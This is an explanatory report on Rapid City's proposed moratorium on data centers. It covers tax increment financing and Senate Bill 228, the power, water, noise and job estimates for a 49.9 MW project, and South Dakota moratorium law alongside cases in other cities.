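Shelton's remarks about TIF came after a long local fight over LibertyLand USA, a planned $125 million theme park with a Western-themed hotel, a conference center and 400 housing units. The council approved TIF for it in September 2025, about a month after approving a separate $27 million district for shops and restaurants, according to Killough of South Dakota News Watch. Residents who doubted it would benefit the city then organized a petition.

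An error in a legal notice forced the council to vote again on LibertyLand and the Catalyst District, a TIF district that will help pay for a sports complex. KOTA Radio reported that LibertyLand passed 7 to 2, with Stephen Tamang and Rod Pettigrew voting against it. The Catalyst District passed 8 to 1, after its supporters cut it from $132 million to $84 million.

The city's voters rejected the LibertyLand TIF in a referendum, after a clear majority of the council had approved the subsidy in September 2025. Steinley doesn't give the date or the tally of the referendum, but it must have taken place between the council's approval and Shelton's press conference in November 2026.

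A similar vote would be of limited use in stopping a data center, though. Residents could try to force one if the council created a new TIF district for the 49.9 MW project, but they are years too late to force one on the creation of District 86. Even if they won, they would remove only the public financing, and a developer with enough money could still build under the 2024 ordinance. Shelton's proposed moratorium would stop the permit as well.

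### What Senate Bill 228 changed

Governor Rhoden signed Senate Bill 228, a tax increment financing (TIF) reform, in March 2026 (DRG News, 2026). Its most important new requirement is that, for any TIF district established after 1 July 2026, a qualified outsider must check whether the expected tax revenue will cover the costs before a council can approve the project plan. *Senate Bill 228* (South Dakota Legislature, 2026) requires the reviewer to be independent of the developer and of any private company that would receive money under the plan.

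A review like this could have been useful in 2022, because a reviewer would probably have asked what would happen if Aesir didn't build its factory. City staff based the original plan for District 86 on a final value of $500 million, but by 2025 the land in the state's record was worth less than $3 million.

The bill also bars districts established after 1 July from overlapping existing ones unless the local governments involved agree. The land in a district must be contiguous, and a road or waterway can't be used to join two distant parcels. A county needs a city's consent to create a district inside that city's limits.

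District 86 avoids the review because it already exists. But if the council amends the district to add more than 25 percent to the original project costs, it must recalculate the base at the current value, and the district loses the increment it has built up so far. The original cost was $14.7 million, so the council could add about $3.7 million without triggering this rule.

The rule would barely restrain a large data center in District 86, because the district has little increment to lose. Raising the base to the 2025 value would cost the fund about $39,000 a year at the assumed tax rate. All the value from a new data center would still count as increment if the council reset the base before construction. The rule is much stricter for a district that already has many buildings.

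The change may be bigger for schools. According to the Department of Revenue's 2025 report, industrial districts are exempt from an extra school levy that local property owners pay to replace revenue lost to TIF. The bill's new wording on that levy covers TIF districts in general and doesn't repeat the exemption. If no other provision preserves the exemption, local owners could pay more when a TIF district grows.

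In *Oversight Review*, a set of letters to state legislators and local officials, Rapid City-area resident Waggoner accuses the city of trying to evade the reform. Waggoner alleges that officials hurried to expand District 84, on East Anamosa Street, before 1 July. The letters also allege that the city diverted $19.4 million from that district to the Catalyst District, replaced the money with sales tax money, and wanted to put a data center in the Catalyst District.

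These are allegations. The letters include emails in which the city's finance director offers to discuss Waggoner's questions, but the emails don't show an unlawful transfer or a plan for a data center. Waggoner's explanation for the hurry is only partly convincing. District 84 dates from 2021, so amending it would not have needed the independent review even after 1 July, although the council might have wanted to avoid the bill's rules on boundaries and added costs.

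The claim about a data center in the Catalyst District also conflicts with statements from the project's backers. Elevate Rapid City wants the district to help pay for the Northline Business Park. Elevate's *Understanding the Proposed Catalyst District TIF Amendment* (2026) says the park "is not planned as a data center site" and recommends the Black Hills Industrial Center for more intensive industry. Elevate is promoting the project, so its statement isn't independent evidence, and the plan can change. But residents can hold Elevate to this public commitment, which leaves the industrial center as the more likely place for a large data center.

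## What would a 49.9-megawatt data center mean for power, water, noise and jobs?

A 49.9 MW data center running at full power would use about as much electricity as 40,000 American households, which is more than Rapid City has. Its water use and noise would depend mainly on how it cooled its servers. It would probably employ a few dozen people at most.

Nobody has published a design for the 49.9 MW project, so every figure given here for it is an estimate. The closest local comparison is a 50 MW facility that a developer proposed in 2024 for McPherson County, on South Dakota's northern border. Leola Data Center's *Application for Conditional Use Permit* (2024) describes four narrow steel buildings beside an electrical substation, with 12,288 servers of 4,050 watts each. The servers alone would draw 49.8 MW. The developer planned that load almost two years before Rapid City drafted its limit,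 so a figure just under 50 MW isn't suspicious in itself.

The table gives rough estimates for the large project and for the two sizes that Sequitor Edge has announced.

| | 2 MW | 10 MW | 49.9 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity a year at full power | 17,520 MWh | 87,600 MWh | 437,124 MWh |
| Households using the same amount | 1,600 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Cost of enough new gas-fired capacity | $5.6 million | $28 million | $140 million |
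| Water a day with evaporative cooling | 10,000 gallons | 50,000 gallons | 250,000 gallons |
| Water a day with a closed loop, after filling | 5 gallons | 26 gallons | 130 gallons |
| Noise at 1,000 feet from a loud design | 34–39 dB | 41–46 dB | 48–53 dB |
| Permanent jobs | 3 (promised) | 3–27 | 3–135 |

### Electricity supply

A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. A data center that drew 49.9 MW continuously would use 437,124 MWh over the 8,760 hours in a year. The household comparison uses the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's figure of about 80,000 homes for every 100 MW.

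The project would use less than 49.9 megawatts on average, because data centers rarely draw their maximum all the time. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) assumes that data centers use half their capacity on average. At that rate, the project would need about 219,000 MWh a year, as much as 20,000 households use.

Sequitor's first phase is much smaller. Black Hills Energy, the local utility, told KOTA Radio that this phase would use about as much energy as a grocery or big-box store. That may be a slight underestimate, since a store uses less power at night and a data center's use doesn't fall much. The comparison certainly wouldn't hold for Sequitor's planned expansion to 10 MW.

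A utility also has to meet its customers' highest combined demand, on the hottest afternoon or the coldest night. A data center runs around the clock, so it adds most of its load to that peak. If the system's peak were 400 MW, a figure used here only for illustration, a 49.9 MW customer would add about 12.5% and a 2 MW customer 0.5%. The actual peak is probably in Black Hills Power's *Energy Facility Plan*, a ten-year plan that the utility updates every two years for state regulators.

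Black Hills Energy is building a gas-fired plant, Lange II, in northwest Rapid City. Haiar's *Black Hills Energy proposes Rapid City power plant* reported that it would produce about 100 MW at peak demand. A 49.9 MW data center could take about half of that. At the groundbreaking, Mayor Salamun said the plant could be "a spark or catalyst" for other developments. BIC Magazine's *Groundbreaking of new power plant in South Dakota* reported that the company expected to have it running by late 2026.

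But the new plant won't add 100 MW of spare capacity. Black Hills Energy's *South Dakota regulatory rate review* describes it as a replacement for the aging Ben French units, which the company plans to decommission in 2027. Unless those units are much smaller than the new plant, the company would probably have to buy power elsewhere or build more capacity to serve a 49.9 MW customer.

### Who pays for new capacity

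Lange II costs $280 million, or about $2,800 per kilowatt of capacity. Basin Electric, a cooperative that supplies power across the Dakotas, expects to pay $2,700 per kilowatt for a new gas plant, compared with about $800 for its existing generation, according to Tri-State Livestock News' *Dakotas discuss data centers*.

At $2,800 a kilowatt, enough new capacity for a 49.9 MW data center would cost about $140 million, but that estimate may be too low. Black Hills Corp., the utility's parent company, plans to spend $1.8 billion on 564 MW of new capacity for a Google data center in Cheyenne, Wyoming, according to CNA's *Black Hills plans $1.8 billion investment to power Google's data center*. At that rate, about $3,200 a kilowatt, the capacity for Rapid City would cost about $160 million.

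The effect on other customers would depend on the data center's contract and how long it stays. If the utility had to recover 10 percent of the $140 million each year, that would come to 3.2 cents for every kilowatt-hour the data center buys at full power, or 6.4 cents at half power. If the data center closed after five years, the plant would have decades of useful life left but no data center to pay for it. The Legislative Research Council's memo warns that residential customers could end up paying for such "stranded assets".

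Black Hills Energy has a special tariff (a published set of prices and terms) for very large customers in Cheyenne. Under it, a data center with a load above 13 MW has to build its own substation and pay for its own power, according to *Why I sponsored my city's data center moratorium*, an opinion piece in The Blaze by the sponsor of a proposed pause in Cheyenne. A 49.9 MW project would exceed that threshold, while Sequitor would stay below it even at 10 MW.

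The sponsor thinks the tariff made sense in the short term but worries about data centers that outgrow their substations and need more from the main grid. So far, customers seem to be paying in advance. Black Hills Corp. (2026) announced that the prospective customer for a 1.8-gigawatt project, 36 times as large as the one in Rapid City, had contributed more than $200 million toward equipment and other costs. Google's agreement also requires the company to cover the full cost of its electricity supply.

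It is unclear whether a large data center in Rapid City would get the same terms. Black Hills Energy's proposed *South Dakota Electric Rate Book* (2026) includes a Large Demand Curtailable Service but marks it as closed. That service wouldn't be equivalent anyway, because curtailable service normally charges customers less if they let the utility cut their power when supplies are short.

South Dakota's Senate Bill 135 requires large data centers to pay for rate increases they cause. The state Public Utilities Commission can also approve a contract for a single large customer. The Leola developer planned to buy electricity from Montana-Dakota Utilities under such a contract. It would have required the data center to pay for substation upgrades and let the utility cut the center's power in an emergency.

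The application doesn't mention who would pay for new power plants, which could cost far more than a substation. Basin Electric requires large customers to help finance generation dedicated to them. Since June 2025 it has received applications for more than 11,000 MW, although its own plants and wind and solar farms produce only about 8,000 MW. Many of those projects will probably never open, so building for all of them would put other customers' money at serious risk.

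### Household bills

A large new customer can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year to sell 1 million MWh, an average of $100 per MWh, and a data center buys another 437,000 MWh. If serving the data center adds $30 million to the utility's annual costs, the average falls to about $90. If it adds $60 million, the average rises to about $111. The average stays at $100 if the added cost is $43.7 million.

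The most encouraging evidence comes from Watten and colleagues, who estimated that data center growth lowered average residential electricity rates by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. Two of the researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund.

Developers may choose states where power is cheap, so the researchers couldn't just compare states with many and few data centers. Instead, they used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, because fiber-optic cables tend to follow interstates and data centers tend to follow the cables. They argued that, apart from its effect on where data centers are built, the 1947 plan would affect today's electricity prices only through a state's population and economy, which they accounted for separately.

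The 6 percent figure applies an estimate from 2015–2024 to the growth since 2019. When the researchers used only the years from 2019 on, the effect was half as large, which would make the reduction about 3 percent. When they looked at changes from one year to the next, they found almost no effect, perhaps because savings take time to reach customers.

They also warned that the result could reverse. Gas turbines and transformers are now scarce and expensive, and a utility that builds for demand that never arrives has to recover the cost from fewer sales than it planned for. A city with little spare generation should take both risks seriously.

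Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reached a more neutral conclusion. According to the Legislative Research Council's memo, they attributed recent rate increases mainly to replacing old equipment and making the grid more resilient, and rates fell in some states with many new data centers. In *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, Wiser (2025) summed up the effect of data centers as "It could go either way". The laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) adds figures for 2025 and also covers the varied effects of growing demand.

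Residential electricity rates rose by 6 percent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. Robin Millican, who worked on a Columbia University review of the research, said that lower rates from growth were "not automatic" and depended on supply, tariffs and how utilities divide costs.

A Cornell University study published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026 examined how utilities divided those costs in 2025, covering four large American grids and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers. Spending on transmission and related infrastructure across the four grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion in 2025, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*.

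According to Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*, data centers caused $8.25 billion of the 2025 total but paid $3.12 billion, or 38 percent of that amount. Households caused just under $3.5 billion and paid more than $16 billion. Utilities often divide such costs based on past consumption, which is zero for a data center that hasn't opened yet.

Households paid at least $12.5 billion more than the costs they caused, while data centers paid about $5.1 billion less than theirs. Even if households had covered that whole shortfall, it would explain only about two-fifths of their overpayment. The rest must have covered costs from other customers who also paid too little.

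The Cornell team estimated that data centers raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by almost 20 percent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and about 17 percent around Dallas–Fort Worth. Household bills rise by a smaller percentage because they also include the cost of power lines. In New York, which has fewer data centers, the team found no clear increase. Rapid City has a far lower concentration of data centers than northern Texas, so these percentages don't apply to it, but the problem with past consumption could arise anywhere.

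Both articles also report that rural households fared worse, by 76 percent, but they apply that figure to different things. CBS News says rural cost increases were up to 76 percent larger than those in cities. Kantra applies the figure to a faster rise in the share of rural households that spend more than 6 percent of their income on energy. Kantra's version is more specific and seems more likely to be right.

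A smaller estimate of the effect on bills comes from researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, who studied 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them. Data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by an estimated $1.70 per megawatt-hour, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. That is $1.70 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, and about 4 percent of the total price increase over the period. The effect on households was smaller where the utility already had experience with large industrial customers.

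*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models a much larger buildout in Texas, where 371 announced projects would together need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case in the model, residential costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused about two-thirds of the increase. Allowing new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents.

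These results conflict less than they seem to, because Watten and colleagues measured average rates over a period when most grids had spare capacity, while the Cornell and Texas researchers looked at places where demand was growing faster than supply. Rapid City is probably closer to the second situation, since one 49.9 MW customer would need half the output of the city's new power plant.

Data centers have both raised and lowered local electricity costs in North Dakota, according to *AI Data Centers* (Mayo, 2026), a North Dakota State University guide that favors development. In Williston, a data center connected to a grid without spare capacity, and local customers paid for the extra transmission. In Ellendale, a 180 MW data center bought wind power that the transmission lines couldn't carry away, which helped cut local electricity costs by about $5 million in 2023. The $5 million figure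 comes from the data center's owner, so it deserves some caution, but the explanation makes sense.

The disagreement among researchers also shows a weakness in Senate Bill 135. If economists with national data can't agree whether data centers raise rates, Black Hills Energy's customers would struggle to prove that one building had raised theirs. A contract that assigns the costs before construction would protect them better. It could include a minimum bill, a long commitment and advance payment for equipment.

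The contract could also require the data center to use less power at peak times. The Cornell team found that cutting use during 22 hours a year could reduce the need for expensive grid upgrades. Leola's contract already allowed the utility to cut power in emergencies.

### Water

Servers turn almost all of their electricity into heat. Evaporative cooling removes this heat by passing warm air over wet surfaces. The water carries the heat away as it evaporates, so the operator has to keep replacing it. A closed loop circulates the same liquid between the servers and outdoor fans or chillers and loses very little of it.

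The memo mentions an estimate that a hyperscale data center could use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. If that estimate is for a 100 MW facility with evaporative cooling, a 49.9 MW one would use about 250,000 gallons a day, or 25 times the 10,000-gallon limit in Rapid City's draft ordinance. At the same rate, even a 2 MW facility would use about as much as the limit allows. Actual use varies with the weather and the equipment, but a large evaporative system would almost certainly exceed the limit.

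A closed-loop system would easily meet the limit. The Leola developer expected to add about 4,000 gallons a month, not counting office use, after an initial fill of about 200,000 gallons. In *How one data center being built in Cheyenne sees their role* (Uplinger, 2025), Colin Sullivan of the developer RelatedDigital said that an 88 MW data center with a closed loop would use about as much water as a 40-person office. These are developers' forecasts, but ten times either amount would still meet the limit.

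The extra electricity is a more serious concern. Sullivan agreed that the Cheyenne system might use "a little bit more energy". The memo's low estimate is 20 percent more. At that rate, about 73,000 of the 437,000 MWh that a 49.9 MW data center used each year would go toward saving water. That is enough electricity for about 6,700 households, and generating it could also use water, because some power plants are water-cooled.

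The draft's limit of 10,000 gallons a day is modest for a city, enough to supply 33 to 40 households using 250 to 300 gallons a day each. If Rapid City used 100 gallons a day for each of its 75,000 residents, including business use, the limit would be about 0.13 percent of the city's total use. The 250,000 gallons for a large evaporative system would be a lot for one building, at about 3.3 percent of the total.

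Cheyenne's experience suggests the lower figure is realistic. According to the moratorium's sponsor, the city's 12 data centers together use about 1.2 percent of its water, an average of 0.1 percent each. Most of the newer ones have closed-loop cooling. The sponsor was more concerned about a future with 40 to 70 data centers, and about the chemicals in their cooling water.

According to the memo, Google's data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, uses 980 million gallons of water a year. That is as much as roughly 10,000 households use. The memo's figure of four million households is wrong, because it works out to 245 gallons per household per year, which is closer to what a household uses in a day. Council Bluffs is still a good example of how much water a very large data center can need.

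The draft's daily water limit could cause trouble for a design that saves water. A 200,000-gallon fill is 20 times the daily maximum, so an operator that filled the system in an afternoon might break the limit on its first day. The city could avoid this with a separate rule for filling and flushing. It should also ask how the operator will dispose of the old coolant.

McPherson County's *Ordinance 2026-1* (2026) would address contamination by requiring every data center to use a closed cooling loop with food-grade coolant (30 percent propylene glycol and 70 percent water) or an approved equivalent. The building's walls would have to be able to hold twice the volume of the coolant in case it leaked.

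Shelton's first concern about water was the use of gray water, which strictly means water drained from sinks, showers and washing machines. People also use the term for treated wastewater, which some data centers use for cooling to save drinking water. In Steinley's account, Shelton didn't explain the concern.

Cooling a data center with reused water has drawbacks. If a city normally returns its treated wastewater to a river, the water that evaporates at the data center never gets there. Reuse also requires new pipes and enough treatment to protect the equipment. In Rapid City, these drawbacks would matter for an evaporative system but hardly at all for a closed loop, which needs too little water to justify building a separate supply.

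### Noise

The noise comes mainly from cooling fans and chillers, which run day and night. Each increase of 10 decibels (dB) means ten times as much sound power, but people usually hear it as about twice as loud. Two identical fans together are only 3 dB louder than one.

In the open, sound from a single source falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. The level at a new distance is the old level minus 20 × log₁₀(new distance ÷ old distance). Walls, hills and wind can change the result by several decibels.

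Mayo puts the noise from the Williston data center, where neighbors sued over it, at about 50 to 55 dB at 800 feet. The figures are approximate because they rest partly on a company's brief about data center noise. At 1,000 feet, the level would be 1.9 dB lower, or about 48 to 53 dB. If the Rapid City project were as loud as Williston's, people in homes at Shelton's 1,000 feet would hear noise about as loud as a refrigerator all night.

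That hum might not be much in a busy part of the city, but it would stand out clearly in a quiet neighborhood. Mayo puts the normal background on a rural night at 30 to 35 dB. Assuming the same equipment for each megawatt, a 10 MW facility would be about 7 dB quieter than a 49.9 MW one. A 2 MW facility would be about 14 dB quieter and come close to blending into the background.

McPherson County's ordinance would allow 55 dB at a home during the day and 45 dB between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. A facility like Williston's would meet the daytime limit at 1,000 feet but would have to be about 1,400 to 2,500 feet away to meet the night limit. The ordinance would also require a mile between a data center and any home, school or church. That would rule out the Leola site, which has a home about 800 feet away. A similar rule in Rapid City would probably rule out most of the city's industrial land.

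Quieter equipment can reduce noise more than distance can. The Leola developer estimated about 31 dB at 800 feet, roughly 20 dB below Williston, because the design cools its servers in tanks of liquid and uses large, slow, low-noise fans. For distance alone to achieve the same reduction, Williston's neighbors would have to live ten times as far away, about a mile and a half. The developer's estimate may be optimistic, but even half that reduction would bring a data center at 1,000 feet under the county's night limit.

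A decibel limit can still miss the sound that bothers people most. The standard measure, dBA, gives less weight to low-frequency sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. But a low hum passes through walls more easily than a high-pitched whine and fades less over distance. A separate limit for low frequencies would help residents who complain of a hum they can hear in bed.

Backup generators are much louder than fans but run far less often. The 88 MW project in Cheyenne applied for permission to install 51 diesel engines, and Sullivan said it would use them only for backup. At that rate, a 49.9 MW facility would have about 29 and a 2 MW one would have one or two. Operators have to test the engines regularly, which produces exhaust containing fine particles and nitrogen oxides that can harm the lungs and heart. The city could limit testing to weekday afternoons. McPherson County's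 ordinance would generally require a solid wall around the generators.

### Jobs and tax revenue

Data center jobs don't rise in proportion to power, because a building needs a few technicians and guards whatever its size, and adding servers doesn't add many more. Sequitor has promised three jobs at 2 MW. At that rate, a 49.9 MW data center would have about 75 jobs, but the Leola developer expected only three to five full-time jobs at 50 MW.

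Other data centers employ more people. Sullivan's comparison with a 40-person office suggests about 40 workers at the 88 MW site, which scales to about 23 at 49.9 MW. The Cornell team estimated an average of 2,700 direct jobs per gigawatt, or about 135 at 49.9 MW. That is probably too high for a facility of this size, since according to the memo, one study found that even hyperscale data centers generally have fewer than 150 full-time employees.

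Glayzer assumed fewer than a dozen jobs at the larger Rapid City project. That number fits the Leola design but may be too low for a data center with many customers and more equipment to maintain. The pay is also uncertain. Sequitor promised an average of $100,000, while the memo describes typical data center jobs as low-wage work in cleaning, maintenance and security.

A project that creates few permanent jobs can still be worthwhile. The Lange II power plant will also create only three, but Black Hills Energy expected it to pay $1.5 million a year in additional property taxes and to employ up to 200 people during construction. Residents don't usually judge a power plant by how many people it employs, and supporters argue that data centers are the same kind of infrastructure. They also argue that local businesses would benefit from faster and more reliable computing.

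The strongest part of the economic case is that, as Mayo points out, a data center can add to the tax base without bringing in thousands of people who need schools and roads. Construction can also employ many workers for a year or two. The Cornell team estimated that a gigawatt of capacity could support about 15,000 jobs across the economy, which works out to about 750 for a 49.9 MW project. But many of those people would work for suppliers elsewhere and wouldn't live in Rapid City.

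Rapid City already benefits from data centers in Wyoming. Black Hills Corp., which has its headquarters in Rapid City, expects the Google project in Cheyenne to add about $150 million to its net income by 2030. Such profits also give the company's local utility a reason to welcome large customers, and therefore an interest in assuring residents that their bills are safe.

A data center's power use is a poor guide to its property tax. Leola's four buildings would draw 25 times as much power as Sequitor's 30,000-square-foot building but cover a total of 16,320 square feet, about half the area. With the servers untaxed, Leola's buildings would bring in about $73,000 a year at an assumed value of $300 a square foot and a tax rate of 1.5 percent.

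A more elaborate data center could pay far more tax. RelatedDigital's 88 MW project in Cheyenne costs $1.2 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, a 49.9 MW data center would cost about $680 million. If a quarter of that were taxable land and buildings, the annual tax would be about $2.6 million, 35 times the estimate for a design like Leola's. A large data center could then repay the industrial park's TIF costs much faster.

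Public incentives reduce the benefit. The Cornell team found that workers gained $180 in income for every dollar of state data center incentives in California, but only $2 in Virginia. A city that bases incentives on a project's megawatts or total price could therefore get very little for its money. McPherson County's ordinance would require each developer to submit a study of expected tax revenue. Rapid City could ask for the same, with the taxable buildings listed separately from the servers.

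## How does a moratorium work in South Dakota, and what have others achieved?

A South Dakota city can stop issuing permits for one kind of development for up to a year while it studies new rules, and it can renew the halt once. Aberdeen and Yankton County both paused data centers in July 2026. By mid-November neither had finished writing its new rules.

### What the statute requires

The power comes from section 11-4-3.1 in the South Dakota Legislature's *Municipal Planning and Zoning*, the chapter of state law on city zoning. It lets a city council adopt a "temporary zoning ordinance" as an emergency measure, on these conditions:

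1. The city is conducting studies, or in good faith intends to conduct them within a reasonable time. A hearing to consider a comprehensive plan, which is a city's long-term plan for land use, also counts.
2. The ordinance protects public health, safety and general welfare by regulating the uses that make up the emergency.
3. The council announces a public hearing in a legal newspaper at least ten days ahead.
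4. The council holds that hearing before it adopts the ordinance, and another before it renews it.
5. The ordinance lasts no more than one year from the day it takes effect. The council can renew it for one year, and the total can't exceed two.

Shelton's "up to one year" is the longest first term the statute allows. The council could choose a shorter term, or repeal the pause once Ordinance 6746 took effect. If a one-year pause began in January 2027 and the council adopted the ordinance in March, as Salamun expects, the city would use only about two months of it. The remaining months would cover the city if the ordinance were postponed again.

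Rapid City should have little trouble showing that it is studying the subject, because staff are still revising Ordinance 6746 in response to public comments. A developer's lawyer might argue that the words "for the purpose of considering a comprehensive plan" apply to the studies as well as the hearing, so studying a single land use isn't enough. The sentence can be read that way, but the same chapter requires all zoning to follow a comprehensive plan, so deciding where data centers belong is arguably part of considering one.

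A challenge to the "emergency" seems more promising, because the statute doesn't define the word. As evidence of an emergency, the council could cite its permissive rules, the unfinished rewrite and the reported 49.9 MW project. A critic could answer that the council itself wrote those rules in 2024, and that nobody has applied for a permit. The council's best reason is probably the gap in the rules, which the mayor and the community development director have acknowledged. That gap exists whoever the developer is, and a pause aimed at Dream Design would look less like a good-faith study.

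A short first term may limit how long a moratorium can last, because the statute mentions only one renewal, of up to a year. On a strict reading, a council that starts with six months can reach 18 months at most, while one that starts with a year can reach 24. A court might decide that the two-year cap is the only limit, but a city that expects its rewrite to run late has some reason to start with a full year.

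### How many votes a pause needs

Shelton said at least six council members would have to agree. That looks right for a full meeting, because Section 11-4-3.1 sets no special majority and six is the smallest majority of a ten-member council. If the city needs only a majority of those present, fewer votes could be enough when members are absent, such as five votes with eight members present.

If the mayor can break a 5–5 tie, five members would be enough, because Salamun has proposed a six-month pause and would presumably vote in favor.

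Landowners might be able to raise the requirement to seven of ten votes. Under section 11-4-5, a zoning ordinance needs two-thirds of the governing body if at least 40 percent of the owners in the proposed district and within 250 feet of it sign a written protest.

The right of protest extends to changes in an existing zoning ordinance, but the chapter doesn't specify whether it covers a temporary ordinance. Even if it does, the 40 percent threshold would be hard to reach for a pause that covered every industrial district in the city. The statute counts a corporation as one owner, so a company couldn't block the pause just because it owned hundreds of acres.

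Under Section 11-4-12, a council can't hold its own hearing or act until it has the Planning Commission's recommendation, and the commission must give ten days' notice of its hearing too. Section 11-4-3.1 mentions only the council's hearing, so a city could argue that an emergency measure may skip the commission. Including it is safer and adds little burden if the city publishes both notices at once. The commission can only recommend, so its opposition doesn't change the number of votes the council needs.

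### Whether voters could have the last word

State law lets voters refer a zoning ordinance, or a change to one, to a ballot. Ordinance 6746 clearly falls under that rule, but a temporary pause may not. South Dakota's constitution exempts laws from referendum if they are necessary for the immediate preservation of public peace, health or safety. The city could argue that an emergency pause qualifies, and opponents could reply that the emergency label alone is not enough.

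A successful petition normally keeps an ordinance from taking effect until the vote. If voters could refer the moratorium to a public vote, its opponents could use a petition to keep the 2024 ordinance in force for months, which might give a developer enough time.

Residents who find Ordinance 6746 too lenient can use a referendum to reject it but not to tighten it. A petition against the new rules would therefore leave the older, weaker ones in place. A moratorium that lasted until after the vote would remove that risk.

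In Sioux Falls, opponents of a rezoning for a hyperscale data center tried to force a public vote but didn't collect enough signatures, according to Sioux Falls Simplified. Opponents of LibertyLand in Rapid City did collect enough. A petition like these would not help if the council voted down a pause, because there would be no ordinance to refer to voters.

### What a pause can and can't stop

During a pause on permits, a developer can still buy land, negotiate with the electric utility and draw up plans. The developer can then be ready to apply when the pause ends, so the city gains only if it has better rules by then.

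Projects that are further along may be entirely exempt from a moratorium if the developer has a vested right, which is a legal right to continue under the old rules after they change. American courts most often recognize a vested right when a developer has a valid permit and has spent substantial money or started building in reliance on it. Some states also protect anyone who has filed a complete application.

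Section 11-4-3.1 doesn't cover applications already filed with the city, so a dispute over one would depend on how South Dakota's courts apply these principles. A developer would have a strong claim with a permit and a half-finished building, but almost none while still talking to the utility.

A moratorium's effect is hardest to predict when a developer has filed a complete application but staff haven't yet acted on it. Data centers are a permitted use in Rapid City's industrial districts, so the developer could argue that the permit was already due and that the city held it back until the pause began. The city could answer that an application is only a request. Glayzer warned that a developer who applied now could build under the old rules, which is most likely to hold if the developer also gets the permit before the rules change.

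Moratoriums elsewhere have generally exempted approved projects. Denver's council voted unanimously in May 2026 for a one-year halt, largely because of a 600,000-square-foot data center that CoreSite was building in the Elyria-Swansea neighborhood. The halt doesn't apply to data centers that already have construction permits, and CoreSite's first phase was well underway, according to Denverite's *Data center moratorium gets unanimous approval in Denver* (2026). Council member Sarah Parady regretted not acting sooner.

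In Utah, Box Elder County adopted a 180-day pause in June, after a fight over the Stratos Project, a hyperscale data center campus that could cover about 20,000 acres. The pause didn't apply to Stratos, because a month earlier the commissioners had transferred control of its land use to a state authority for 50 years. A resident, Brigette Cottam, asked why the county hadn't proposed a pause "before, when there could have been a chance to save this place", as Utah Public Radio reported in *Box Elder County passes moratorium on future data centers* (2026).

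Rapid City is in a better position than either place because, by mid-November, it had issued no data center permit and had no application for one. A pause that took effect before that changed would cover both Sequitor Edge and the reported 49.9 MW project.

### Microsoft's application in Aurora

The law requires a council to give public notice before it adopts a moratorium, so developers know how long they have left to file applications.

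The city council of Aurora, a large suburb of Denver, voted unanimously on 23 November 2026 to stop reviewing new data center applications across much of the city until 30 September 2027 or until new rules are ready, whichever comes first. According to Out Front Magazine, residents learned days later that Microsoft had applied, hours before the pause took effect, to build a data center of roughly 385,000 square feet.

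The council had turned down a six-month pause in August and an indefinite one in October. If it had acted in August, Microsoft's November application would have come too late, but the company might have avoided the pause by filing in the summer. Microsoft's plans still have to pass Aurora's existing review.

On the evening of the vote, Aurora's mayor announced that another company, Vantage Data Centers, had abandoned a 500 MW project that would have been the largest announced in Colorado. The pause hadn't yet begun, so it can't be credited with the withdrawal, although months of public opposition may have contributed. The pause leaves undeveloped land on the city's eastern side open to data centers, so Aurora was partly steering development away from homes. Rapid City could do the same by pausing permits in some industrial areas and not others.

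Rapid City's one protection against a last-minute filing is the 2024 ordinance, which requires proof that the utilities have agreed to supply the site. A developer who filed without those agreements would have an incomplete application and a weak claim to a vested right. The requirement would be a serious obstacle for a 49.9 MW project, a smaller one for Sequitor's 2 MW project, and none for a developer who already had the agreements.

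Developers already know from Shelton's call and the mayor's proposal that a pause is possible. Anyone with a nearly complete application has an incentive to finish it while the council debates. Even council members who haven't decided how to vote therefore have a reason to want a quick decision.

### A pause or a permanent ban

A moratorium expires automatically and is justified by a promised study. A ban is an ordinary change to the zoning code that has no expiry date, and the council can adopt one without showing an emergency. The mid-November draft of Ordinance 6746 already includes a partial ban, which covers hyperscale data centers.

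A permanent ban can follow a moratorium. Some Denver council members want to use their city's pause to move toward a complete ban, while the mayor's administration wants new rules that let development continue. A speaker in Box Elder County, Utah, cited Monterey Park, California. Utah Public Radio, citing the Guardian, reported that Monterey Park had recently become the first American city to ban data centers permanently. If a council has already decided it doesn't want data centers, a ban could be faster than a pause because the council wouldn't have to settle on decibel limits and setbacks.

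The usual objection to a ban is that it denies owners the right to profit from their land. Tallmadge Richmond, the planning director of Montrose County, Colorado, told residents who wanted a ban that this is "considered bad practice". KVNF's *Montrose County Drafts Data Center Regulations* reported that the county instead plans to allow data centers under the strictest standards it has ever written. Lois Reich, a resident, answered that data center companies break such rules and treat the fines as a cost of doing business.

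Zoning law has always let governments stop owners from using land in some profitable ways, and an industrial lot without a data center can still hold a factory or a warehouse. Owners have a much stronger claim when a rule leaves their land with no economic use, which a ban on one kind of building almost never does. Rapid City's 2024 ordinance somewhat strengthens the owners' objection, because someone may have bought industrial land believing a data center would be allowed. That buyer could reasonably call a moratorium unfair, but expecting to be allowed to build doesn't create a vested right to do so.

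A pause takes less from owners because it delays a use without ending it. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically require compensation. It also suggested that pauses longer than a year deserve special skepticism. Shelton's one-year request doesn't exceed that length, but a renewal would.

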